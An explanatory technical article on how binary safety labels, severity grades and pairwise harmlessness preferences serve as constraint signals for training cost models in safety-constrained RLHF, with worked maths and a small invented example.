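# Binary safety labels, severity grades and pairwise safety preferences as constraint signals for training language models

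## What are the three kinds of safety annotation, and what is a constraint signal?

Safety-constrained training adjusts a language model to make its responses as helpful as possible while keeping their harm within a set limit. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's responses, a second network learns to predict those judgements, and the language model learns to write responses that the second network scores highly. The limit on harm also has to come from human judgement, which annotators can supply in three forms. A binary safety label marks a single response as safe or unsafe. A severity grade places a single response on an ordered scale, such as none, minor, moderate and severe. A harmlessness preference records which of two responses to the same prompt is less harmful, regardless of which is more helpful. The constraint signal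 is the information in these annotations that training can use to determine whether a limit on harm is exceeded, and by how much.

### Why annotators judge help and harm separately

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal consequences, while another is complete and well organised, which makes it both more helpful and more harmful. An annotator who must pick a single winner has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the dataset records only the final choice. A developer who later wants a stricter or more permissive model cannot recover the two separate judgements from that choice. If annotators instead judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the developer can weigh them during training and change the balance without paying for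 new annotation.

There is some experimental support for this. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, a dataset from the same Peking University group, trained versions of Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 compare each with the original. The version trained on separate judgements won 85.57% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness, while the version trained on one composite ranking won 65.07% and 68.64%. But the training algorithms also differed, and only the first included an explicit constraint on harm, so the gap can't be attributed to the separate judgements alone.

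The group's later and larger dataset shows a smaller difference. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison on three Llama-based models. Models trained on separate judgements had helpfulness win rates of 87.3% to 87.8% over the starting models, compared with 81.4% to 84.3% for those trained on composite judgements. On harmlessness, the advantage was about five or six points for two models and nearly nothing for the third (86.5% against 86.1%). The two approaches again used different algorithms. The argument that separate annotation preserves information is sound regardless of these figures, but the size of the practical benefit is uncertain.

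### The constrained objective

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the language model, also called the policy, gives that response. A reward model $R(x,y)$, trained on helpfulness preferences, scores how helpful the response is. A cost model $C(x,y)$ gives it a cost, a number that rises with harm. The training problem is then

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right]\le d,$$

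where the averages run over prompts and over the responses that the policy itself writes. In words: make responses as helpful as possible on average, without drifting far from a reference model, while average cost stays at or below $d$.

The middle term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference model is usually the model before this stage of training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy could start to produce text unlike anything the reward and cost models were trained on, and their scores for such text are unreliable.

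The threshold is the cost value that separates acceptable from unacceptable. For a single response it is usually zero, with positive costs for unsafe responses and negative costs for safe ones. For the average it is $d$, which the developer chooses. (Readers who go to the original should know that Dai and colleagues write the constraint as $\mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$, so their $d$ has the opposite sign. In the convention used above, their three rounds of training had limits of 0, −3 and −3; the last two require the average response to lie well on the safe side of zero.)

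Their formulation first required every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response meets a limit. The average can meet its limit even when some individual responses exceed it.

To solve the constrained problem, Dai and colleagues turn it into one without a constraint, using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Leaving the KL term aside for a moment, the problem becomes

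$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]+\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]-d\big)\Big].$$

The multiplier is the price of harm in units of reward. Suppose a response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. At $\lambda=0.5$ its reward minus weighted cost is 2, and training encourages it; at $\lambda=2$ the same quantity is −1. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the policy at the current price. The second updates the price:

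$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big),$$

with $\alpha$ a step size and a moving average of recent cost-model outputs standing in for the expectation. When average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm becomes more expensive. When it is below, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive.

The *Safe RLHF* implementation puts half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost, and divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. The penalty therefore has a weight of $\beta/2$ for any value of $\lambda$, so changing $\lambda$ shifts the balance between reward and cost without changing the pull toward the reference model.

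A simpler alternative is to maximise $R-\nu C$ with a constant penalty weight $\nu$ chosen in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. At 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, one objective improved while the other got worse. The moderate values, 1 and 2, did better but fell short of the adaptive method in GPT-4's judgement. With a fixed $\nu$, nobody has to specify where the cost limit lies, whereas the update of $\lambda$ depends on that limit at every step. A cost model that ranks responses correctly but puts zero in the wrong place would therefore move $\lambda$ in the wrong direction.

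### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from comparisons rather than from scores that annotators write down, and cost models can learn from comparisons as well. The link between a comparison and a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is a score and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two responses to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

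The chance of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives a probability of about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. To fit the model, a developer adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset.

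The same formula works for harm, with cost in place of reward. In the notation of *Safe RLHF*, the "winner" $y_w$ of a harm comparison is the *more harmful* response, because it should have the higher cost.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate score network. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. It starts from the objective above without the harm constraint: maximise expected reward minus the KL penalty. That problem has an exact solution,

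$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big),$$

in which the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

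The last term is hard to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the reference model and the annotated pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

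The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the initial loss on every pair is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair drops to about 0.626 with $\beta=0.1$.

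DPO is useful for training from a fixed safety dataset because it needs no new responses, whereas *Safe RLHF* has the policy write new responses throughout training and scores each one with the reward and cost models. However, the DPO loss can represent only one preference relation. It contains no cost or threshold, so a limit on harm has to come from the choice of pairs or from an additional term.

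### What annotators do

Most of this work uses a two-stage annotation procedure. In the first stage, as Ji and colleagues describe it for *BeaverTails*, an annotator checks a prompt and one response together against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm, financial crime and misinformation about ethics, law or safety. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category.

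Annotators judge the question and answer together, so a dangerous question with an answer that defuses the danger is a safe pair. Under the annotators' guide, a response that simply agrees with a bigoted remark is unsafe because it offers no rebuttal. Factual errors count only where they affect safety, law or morality. In the guide's examples, a wrong answer about what happened on January 6th is safe, but a wrong answer about how much salt a person can safely eat is unsafe.

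In the second stage, an annotator sees one prompt with several responses, already labeled for safety, and ranks them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Under the guide, the most harmless answer is the one that best removes the risk in the question. A flat refusal is safe, but an answer that adds advice, facts or legal guidance ranks higher. For helpfulness, annotators are supposed to ignore law and morality and judge only how well the response does what the user wanted, so a detailed plan for a crime ranks above a vague one.

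One rule links the stages. No unsafe response may rank above a safe one for harmlessness, and the guide treats any such ranking as a logical error. Harmlessness rankings in these datasets therefore depend on the binary labels. An annotator who thinks a label is wrong can flag it, and the researchers then re-examine the comparisons that involve that response. The team first tried to collect everything in one pass, but gave up after two weeks, when disagreements over what counted as harmless had made a large part of the ranking data unusable.

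The full *BeaverTails* release has 333,963 safety annotations covering 99,734 distinct prompt–response pairs, with more than three people labelling each pair on average. The pairs come from 16,851 prompts. The release also includes 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. A little over 55% of the safety annotations are "unsafe", but most of the prompts come from earlier red-teaming work, in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers, so this proportion is weak evidence of how common unsafe responses are in ordinary use.

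Dai and colleagues used the same scheme in three successive rounds. In each round, the current model wrote three to six responses per prompt, and $k$ responses yield $k(k-1)/2$ pairs to compare. Their harmlessness data store each pair with the two binary labels, coded +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and their helpfulness data cover the same pairs without these labels. From the second round, the researchers also added new attack prompts. Because the responses came from the model in training, the later rounds concentrated on what that model still got wrong, whereas a dataset that someone else collected from another model has no mechanism for doing this.

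Neither dataset grades severity. *PKU-SafeRLHF* does, so it has all three kinds of annotation. It contains 44.6k prompts and 265k prompt–response pairs labelled safe or unsafe. Each unsafe pair also has one of three severity levels, from harm that an individual can put right to harm on a national scale, and one or more of 19 harm categories, revised from the earlier 14. The 166.8k preference items include comparisons that rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately and comparisons that combine them. Only the separate comparisons contain harmlessness preferences in the strict sense. The data are public under a licence that excludes commercial use.

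How the dataset was built affects how far its grades generalise. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, following instructions to produce questions of rising severity, so the mix of severity levels reflects the dataset's design rather than what users ask. GPT-4 proposed labels with reasons, and human annotators accepted or revised the labels.

Ji and colleagues also told annotators to rank two responses for harmlessness even when both had the same severity level, unless their content was nearly identical. In one published item, the user wants to steal classified information from a government database, and both responses explain how. Both have the label "unsafe" and the grade "severe", but one is still ranked as less harmful.

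### One prompt, four responses

An invented example shows all three forms. A user writes that the city's water company has cut off the supply by mistake, and asks how to get back at it. Response A explains how to complain and claim compensation, and warns against illegal retaliation. Response B refuses in one sentence. Response C drafts abusive messages to the call-centre staff. Response D plans how to poison the reservoir. A and B are both safe, but A is safer under the *BeaverTails* guide, which ranks guidance above a bare refusal. C matches *PKU-SafeRLHF*'s examples of minor harm, which include verbal abuse, and D matches its examples of severe harm, which include polluting a major water source.

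| Response | Binary safety label | Severity grade | Less harmful than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complaint procedure and warning | safe | none | B, C, D |
| B: one-sentence refusal | safe | none | C, D |
| C: abusive messages | unsafe | minor | D |
| D: plan to poison the reservoir | unsafe | severe | no other response |

The first two forms require four judgements each, one per response. The last column lists six harmlessness preferences, one for every pair: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Four of the pairs are mixed-safety, meaning one response is safe and the other unsafe. The other two are A and B, both safe, and C and D, both unsafe. Helpfulness needs a separate ranking, in which an annotator who followed the guide strictly might well put D first.

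## What does each form tell a learner, and what does it leave out?

Annotators can describe the four responses to the water-company prompt with four binary labels, four severity grades or six harmlessness preferences. One way to compare these forms is to measure how much information each judgement can carry, usually in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

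### How much can one judgement carry?

A binary safety label has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. A grade on a scale with $k$ levels carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 2 bits for a scale of none, minor, moderate and severe. One comparison between two responses, with no ties allowed, carries at most 1 bit. A full ranking of $n$ responses has $n!$ possible orders, so it carries at most $\log_2 n!$ bits. With four responses there are 24 orders, or about 4.6 bits. Comparing every pair of the four takes six comparisons, which also carry at most about 4.6 bits if the answers are consistent, because 40 of the 64 possible sets of answers contain a contradiction such as A below B, B below C and C below A.

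For the water-company prompt, the labels can therefore carry at most 4 bits, a ranking 4.6 and the grades 8. If the annotators have already given the labels, a ranking adds at most 2 bits, because the *BeaverTails* rule keeps A and B above C and D, which leaves only four possible orders.

Most real annotations fall short of these ceilings. If nearly all labels come out the same way, each one is easy to predict in advance and adds little. When a fraction $p$ of responses is unsafe, an error-free label carries on average

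$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At 55% unsafe, about the proportion in *BeaverTails*, this comes to 0.99. At 1% unsafe it is 0.08, so a hundred labels carry about 8 bits between them. Errors reduce the figure further. With evenly split labels and annotators who get one in ten wrong at random, a label carries $1-H(0.1)\approx 0.53$ bits, and with one in five wrong it carries 0.28. A noisy grade on a fine scale can be worth less than a clean label.

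*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) compared the two methods in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, such as estimating the distance between two cities. In all seven, people who compared items directly made fewer errors, or disagreed less where no right answer existed, than people whose numeric scores were converted into comparisons. Sorting a set of scores gives every comparison, while the scores can't be recovered from the comparisons. If people compared two items by scoring each one and subtracting, scores would never do worse, because processing data cannot add information to it (the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory). People apparently don't compare items this way, so the theorem doesn't apply here.

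Shah and colleagues also worked out when comparisons give better estimates than scores. If annotators make $n$ judgements spread evenly over $m$ items, the expected squared error per item grows in proportion to $m/n$ for both methods, so comparisons are more accurate if the noise in each one is low enough. But the analysis fixes the average of the true scores at zero in advance, because comparisons cannot determine it, so it measures only how well each method recovers the items' positions relative to one another. To set a limit on harm, the developer also needs to know where the whole set lies on the harm scale.

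### Why comparisons cannot locate the boundary

Take a cost function $C(x,y)$ and add to it any function $f$ that depends on the prompt alone:

$$C'(x,y)=C(x,y)+f(x).$$

For two responses to the same prompt, the added term cancels:

$$C'(x,y_w)-C'(x,y_l)=C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l).$$

The Bradley–Terry model computes the probability of each harm comparison only from this difference, so every comparison in the dataset is exactly as probable under $C'$ as under $C$. More data does not help, because the same would be true of any further comparison. Without changing the fit, a large enough $f(x)$ gives all responses to a prompt a positive cost, so they all count as unsafe, and a sufficiently negative $f(x)$ makes them all count as safe.

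Suppose the four responses have the costs in the second column below.

| Response | Original cost | Shifted by −2 | Shifted by +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complaint procedure and warning | −3 | −5 | −1 |
| B: one-sentence refusal | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| C: abusive messages | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| D: plan to poison the reservoir | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The probability that an annotator finds D more harmful than C is $\sigma(4)\approx 0.98$ in all three columns, and the probabilities for the other five pairs also match. Yet the abusive messages are safe in the third column, and the one-sentence refusal is unsafe in the fourth.

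The same ambiguity affects reward models but is harmless there. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $f(x)$. It states that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities, as shown above, and lead to the same best policy. Because the policy chooses responses but not prompts, adding $f(x)$ to the reward changes every policy's average reward by the same amount, $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$, and leaves their order unchanged.

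A constraint is different because it compares the average with a fixed number. Under the shifted cost, the requirement $\mathbb{E}[C'(x,y)]\le d$ amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le d-\mathbb{E}[f(x)].$$

The shift has changed the limit, and by an amount that the comparisons leave completely open. (If the developer fixes the Lagrange multiplier in advance, no limit enters the calculation and the shift is harmless again.)

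A network trained on comparisons outputs a number for each response, but where zero falls on that scale depends on the network's starting weights, architecture and training details. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces in use, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute quantity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) applies this to filters that block unsafe output, noting that a Bradley–Terry score needs an extra calibration step before it can be treated as a probability. To calibrate a safety filter, the developer must still label some individual responses as acceptable or unacceptable.

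Comparisons can determine the relative positions of items only if they link those items, directly or through a chain of other items. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the comparisons connect all the items. Harmlessness datasets don't meet this condition, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore determine the scores for each prompt only up to an unknown constant, which can differ between prompts. A neural network can't choose each constant freely because it uses the same weights for all prompts, but this restriction carries no information about harm.

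To get definite Bradley–Terry scores, statisticians either set one reference item's score to zero or require all the scores to sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the zero-sum rule gives the smallest total variance in the estimated scores, and recommends it. The rule would be a poor choice for harm, because if the harm scores of the responses to each prompt had to sum to zero, some answers to a question about baking bread would have positive harm scores unless all the answers tied. Setting a reference item to zero works better than the zero-sum rule, provided that item is at the boundary between safe and unsafe.

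### A binary label is a comparison with an imagined response

Dai and colleagues use this idea to bring safety labels into the Bradley–Terry model. For each prompt they imagine a virtual response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary, so that $C(x,y_0)=0$. An unsafe response should come out as more harmful than $y_0$, and a safe one as less harmful. The probability of the first outcome is

$$P(y\text{ more harmful than }y_0)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)-C(x,y_0)\big)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big),$$

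and that of the second is $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. With $s=+1$ for a response labelled unsafe and $s=-1$ for one labelled safe, both cases become $\sigma(s\,C(x,y))$. Nobody has to write the virtual response, because the formula uses only its cost. The result is ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for fitting a yes-or-no outcome.

At its original cost of −1, response B receives the label "safe" with probability $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. Adding 2 to every cost lowers that probability to 0.27 and raises the loss on that label from 0.31 to 1.31. The shift no longer cancels because it changes the costs of the real responses but leaves the virtual response at zero. Since the virtual response has a cost of zero for every prompt, the labels also put the costs of responses to different prompts on a common scale. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified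 Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that for any prompt, some response has a cost of exactly zero.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, apply the same argument outside language, to tasks such as robot navigation where people judge trajectories (sequences of situations and actions). They treat a safety label as a comparison between the labelled trajectory and a hypothetical one whose true cost equals the limit $d$ and whose learned cost is zero. The learner then doesn't need a numerical value for $d$, because the annotators apply the limit when they label.

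A binary label doesn't show how far a response is from the boundary between safe and unsafe. C and D get the same label, though one involves abusive messages and the other a poisoned reservoir. In principle, disagreement among annotators could indicate the distance. If 73% of them called B safe, the logistic formula would put its cost at about −1, but with only a few labels per response, that estimate is very rough. If everyone agrees, the likelihood keeps rising as the costs of unsafe responses go up and those of safe ones go down, so the labels alone set no finite value. A label also doesn't guarantee the correct sign in a model that also learns from comparisons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a toy example in which numerous ranking terms push a response labelled safe to a positive cost of about 0.1.

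### A severity grade is a comparison with several boundaries

A grade extends the same idea. Let the levels be 0 for none, 1 for minor, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. Between neighbouring levels lies a boundary: $\tau_0$ separates none from minor, $\tau_1$ minor from moderate, and $\tau_2$ moderate from severe. The ordinal logistic model, also called ordered logit, assumes

$$P(\text{grade above }k)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)-\tau_k\big).$$

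The probability of a grade is the difference between two of these values. With boundaries at 0, 2 and 4, response C, whose cost is 1, has a 73% chance of a grade above none, 27% above minor and 5% above moderate. The chance of each grade is therefore 27% for none, 46% for minor, 22% for moderate and 5% for severe. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out the general form of this model and note that with two levels it reduces to binary classification with a single threshold.

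Each boundary can have its own virtual response, just as the line between safe and unsafe does. A grade of minor then means that the response is more harmful than the one on the none–minor line and less harmful than the ones on the two higher lines. A training objective called the all-threshold loss adds up one logistic term for each of these comparisons:

$$-\log\sigma(C-\tau_0)-\log\sigma(\tau_1-C)-\log\sigma(\tau_2-C).$$

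For response C, this loss is 0.68. If the annotator had graded it moderate, the loss would be 1.68, and if severe, 4.68, so larger errors produce a larger loss. The three comparisons are not independent, because any response above the moderate–severe line is also above the two lower lines. Only four of the eight combinations can occur, so a four-level grade carries at most 2 bits, not 3.

All three forms now fit one pattern. In each case the model takes the cost of a response, subtracts the cost of a reference point and passes the difference through the logistic function:

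| Form | Reference point | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness preference | another real response $y'$ | $P(y\text{ more harmful})=\sigma(C(x,y)-C(x,y'))$ |
| Binary safety label | the boundary at zero | $P(\text{unsafe})=\sigma(C(x,y))$ |
| Severity grade | each boundary $\tau_k$ in turn | $P(\text{grade above }k)=\sigma(C(x,y)-\tau_k)$ |

This unification rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that all the judgements share a noise level, so that a gap of 1 means 73% agreement whether annotators compare two responses or label one. The experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest otherwise, at least for numeric scores. The second is that every judgement reflects a single scale of harm. When annotators rank one harmless response above another, they seem to judge how well each steers the user away from danger, which is not quite what a safety label records. A model that gives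 each response a single harm value has to put both kinds of judgement on the same scale.

### What converts into what

The reference points determine which annotations a developer can derive from others without asking the annotators again. The table below shows this for the four water-company responses. It assumes that a response labelled safe has the grade "none", and that annotators applied the standards consistently.

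| Starting from | Binary labels recovered | Grades recovered | Preferences recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four binary labels | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 (A and B are "none") | 4 of 6 (the mixed-safety pairs) |
| Four severity grades | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 (all but A and B) |
| Six harmlessness preferences | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

A developer can turn severity grades into binary labels by choosing a cut-off. A developer with a more permissive policy could accept minor harm by moving the cut-off from just above "none" to one level higher, without new annotation. Grades also rank any two responses on different levels. They leave A and B tied because both have the same grade, and would have left C and D tied too if both had been severe.

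Binary labels rank two responses only when one is safe and the other is unsafe. A prompt with $s$ safe and $u$ unsafe responses has $s\times u$ such pairs, so an even split gives the most pairs for a fixed number of responses. If all the responses are unsafe, the labels can't rank any of them, which is a problem when the developer wants the model to prefer abusive messages to a poisoning plan.

The derived pairs also differ slightly from pairs that annotators judged directly. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that converting scores into comparisons preserves all the information only if both have the same kind of random error, and reports experiments in which their errors differ in kind.

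Preferences by themselves yield neither labels nor grades, but they can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a developer has the full ranking of the four responses and learns that B is safe and C is unsafe. Then A must be safe and D unsafe, so two labels are enough to classify all four. *Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies a general version of this problem, in which a learner must find which of $K$ items exceed a quality threshold. The learner can compare two items (a duel) or take a noisy direct measurement of one item (a pull). Duels can at best rank the items, so some pulls are unavoidable. The paper's method alternates between ranking the items with duels and using pulls in a binary search for the threshold. In the paper's examples, the number of pulls grows as $\log^2 K$, while without duels it grows at least in proportion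 to $K$. Most items in these examples are far from the threshold, which favours the method.

*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives an earlier result for classifiers, which have to label new items as well as the ones at hand. It shows that comparisons reduce the problem to learning a single cut-off on a ranked list. The number of labels needed then no longer depends on how complicated the classifier is, although the number of comparisons still does.

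These savings are hard to get from a fixed safety dataset because both methods choose each question based on earlier answers and assume that annotators can compare any two items. Harmlessness preferences rank only responses to the same prompt, so every prompt needs its own search. With four responses, the boundary could lie in five places, and a binary search takes two or three labels instead of four. Comparing harm across prompts would allow a much longer ranking, but the datasets described so far contain no such comparisons.

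A different kind of comparison can help locate the boundary. *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) proposes asking people which of two items is harder to classify, alongside the usual question of which is more likely to be positive. Items near the boundary are harder to classify, so the answers help locate it with less direct labelling. In safety annotation, the equivalent would be to ask which of two responses is harder to label as safe or unsafe. That is a plausible question for an annotator, though the idea comes from general classification rather than work on harm.

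### Order without distance

Severity grades are ordered, but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal. Coding none, minor, moderate and severe as 0, 1, 2 and 3 implies that severe harm is three times as bad as minor harm. On the *PKU-SafeRLHF* scale, where severe harm is national in reach, a factor of three looks far too small. The ordinal logistic model avoids this coding by estimating the boundaries between grades from the data. But the distance between two estimated boundaries reflects how consistently annotators tell the levels apart. If they never confuse minor with severe, the model places the two far apart, even if the difference in harm is small but easy to spot.

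A comparison gives even less information about distance. It gives the direction of a difference, and the Bradley–Terry model can infer the size only from how often annotators disagree. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that disagreement is the wrong measure of size. Nearly everyone prefers a text without a spelling mistake to the same text with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice frequencies are close to 100%, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison for each pair, which can't show how often annotators disagree.

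When each pair is compared only once, the ranking alone determines the fitted distances. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) gives the example of an agent that moves across a grid and can take a good route, a bad one or a slightly worse one. The three comparisons give the correct order, but they do not show that the good route is far better than the other two. The water-company ranking has the same problem. If scores are fitted to its six comparisons, with a mild penalty on large values to keep them finite, the gap between C and D equals the gap between A and B. This happens because reversing the order and swapping "more harmful" with "less harmful" gives the same six comparisons. A network trained on thousands of prompts may do better by generalising from pairs on which annotators disagreed, but it then relies on a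 link between disagreement and the size of the gap, which Whitfill and Slocum dispute.

The size of a preference matters whenever training has to trade one prompt against another. Whitfill and Slocum describe one model that corrects a critical medical error on one prompt and a second model that has slightly better wording on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the medical correction is worth 100 units and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2. They prove that no algorithm given only such comparisons can pick the most preferred model under every possible set of preferences.

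Even with binary labels added, a ranking may still not show whether the average cost is within a limit. If A, B and C still have costs of −3, −1 and 1, changing D's cost from 5 to 2 leaves the ranking and all four labels the same, but it lowers the average cost from 0.5 to −0.25, from above a limit of zero to below it. Li and colleagues make the same point about rankings and expected cost in general.

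Annotators can also be asked how much better one response is than another, and several preference datasets let them answer "slightly better" or "significantly better". Developers have often assigned numbers to these answers by hand. For Llama 2, its 2023 language model, Meta experimented with requiring score gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four strengths of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues criticise such values as arbitrary. They instead apply the ordinal model to the difference between two scores and learn the boundaries between "slightly" and "significantly" from the data. Their models predict the strength of a held-out preference to within one level about 85% of the time. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats a graded answer as an estimate of the probability that one response is preferable, and assumes that these estimates are correct on average across annotators.

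Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for each of more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons alone. This shows that the amounts are more than noise, but the test was lenient because only the first model had trained on the amounts being predicted. The payments were also hypothetical, and the pairs concerned general quality more than harm.

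Pairwise preferences don't show where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses lies, even when they precisely record how strong each preference is. "Significantly less harmful" and "worth five dollars more" both describe the difference between two responses to one prompt, and adding $f(x)$ to every cost leaves that difference unchanged. With a dollar value for each of the six water-company pairs, a developer would know how much worse D is than C, but would still need a label or a grade to know whether C is acceptable.

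## Does a cost model need rankings as well as safe/unsafe labels?

A cost model needs some labels or grades, because comparisons alone don't fix its zero point. It is less clear whether it also needs comparisons, since labels already show which side of the boundary a response is on. If labels are enough, annotators can skip the harmlessness ranking in the second stage and rank responses only for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on both labels and rankings, and report that a plain safety classifier did much worse. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (October 2025, revised 2026) argues instead that the rankings do damage, and trains on labels alone.

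### The loss, term by term

Dai and colleagues train the cost model on pairs in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response, $y_l$ the less harmful one, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are their labels, $+1$ for unsafe and $-1$ for safe. The loss on one such item is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big).$$

The first term, the ranking term, is small when the more harmful response has a clearly higher cost. The other two are label terms, one for each response, and each compares its response with the virtual response at zero. They are small when unsafe responses have clearly positive costs and safe ones clearly negative costs. Training minimises the average of this loss over all items. In the second and third rounds, the researchers also added 0.01 times the average squared cost to keep the costs from growing without limit.

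The four responses to the water-company prompt show what each term contributes. With the costs used earlier (−3 for the complaint procedure A, −1 for the refusal B, 1 for the abusive messages C and 5 for the poisoning plan D), four of the six pairs have these losses:

| Pair, more harmful first | Ranking term | Label term for the first | Label term for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A (both safe) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
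| D and C (both unsafe) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| C and B (mixed) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| D and A (mixed) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

When one response in a pair is safe and the other is unsafe, the ranking term adds little information beyond the labels. Once the unsafe response's cost is well above zero and the safe one's is well below it, the gap is large and the ranking term is close to zero. When both responses have the same label, only the ranking term depends on which one has the higher cost. If A and B swapped costs, their label terms would still add up to 0.36, but the ranking term would rise from 0.13 to 2.13.

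The order within the safe and unsafe groups matters when the cost model is used to train a policy. Reinforcement learning makes a response more probable if it scores better than the policy's usual response to the same prompt. Suppose the policy currently answers the water-company prompt only with variants of C and D. If the cost model gives them all the same cost, training won't favor abusive messages over a poisoning plan. A cost model that ranks them correctly moves the policy toward the lesser harm, even before the policy has produced any safe responses. Among safe responses, the rankings let training favor those that offer guidance over one-sentence refusals.

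A classifier trained on labels alone also gives unsafe responses different scores. Its raw output, the logit, is the logarithm of the odds that a response is unsafe. But the logit measures the classifier's confidence, which can differ from how bad the harm would be. Messages full of insults (C) may be easier to recognise as unsafe than a reservoir plan written like an engineering memo (D), in which case C would get a higher cost than D. In most data, more harmful responses may well be easier to recognise, and the classifier's ranking would then be roughly right.

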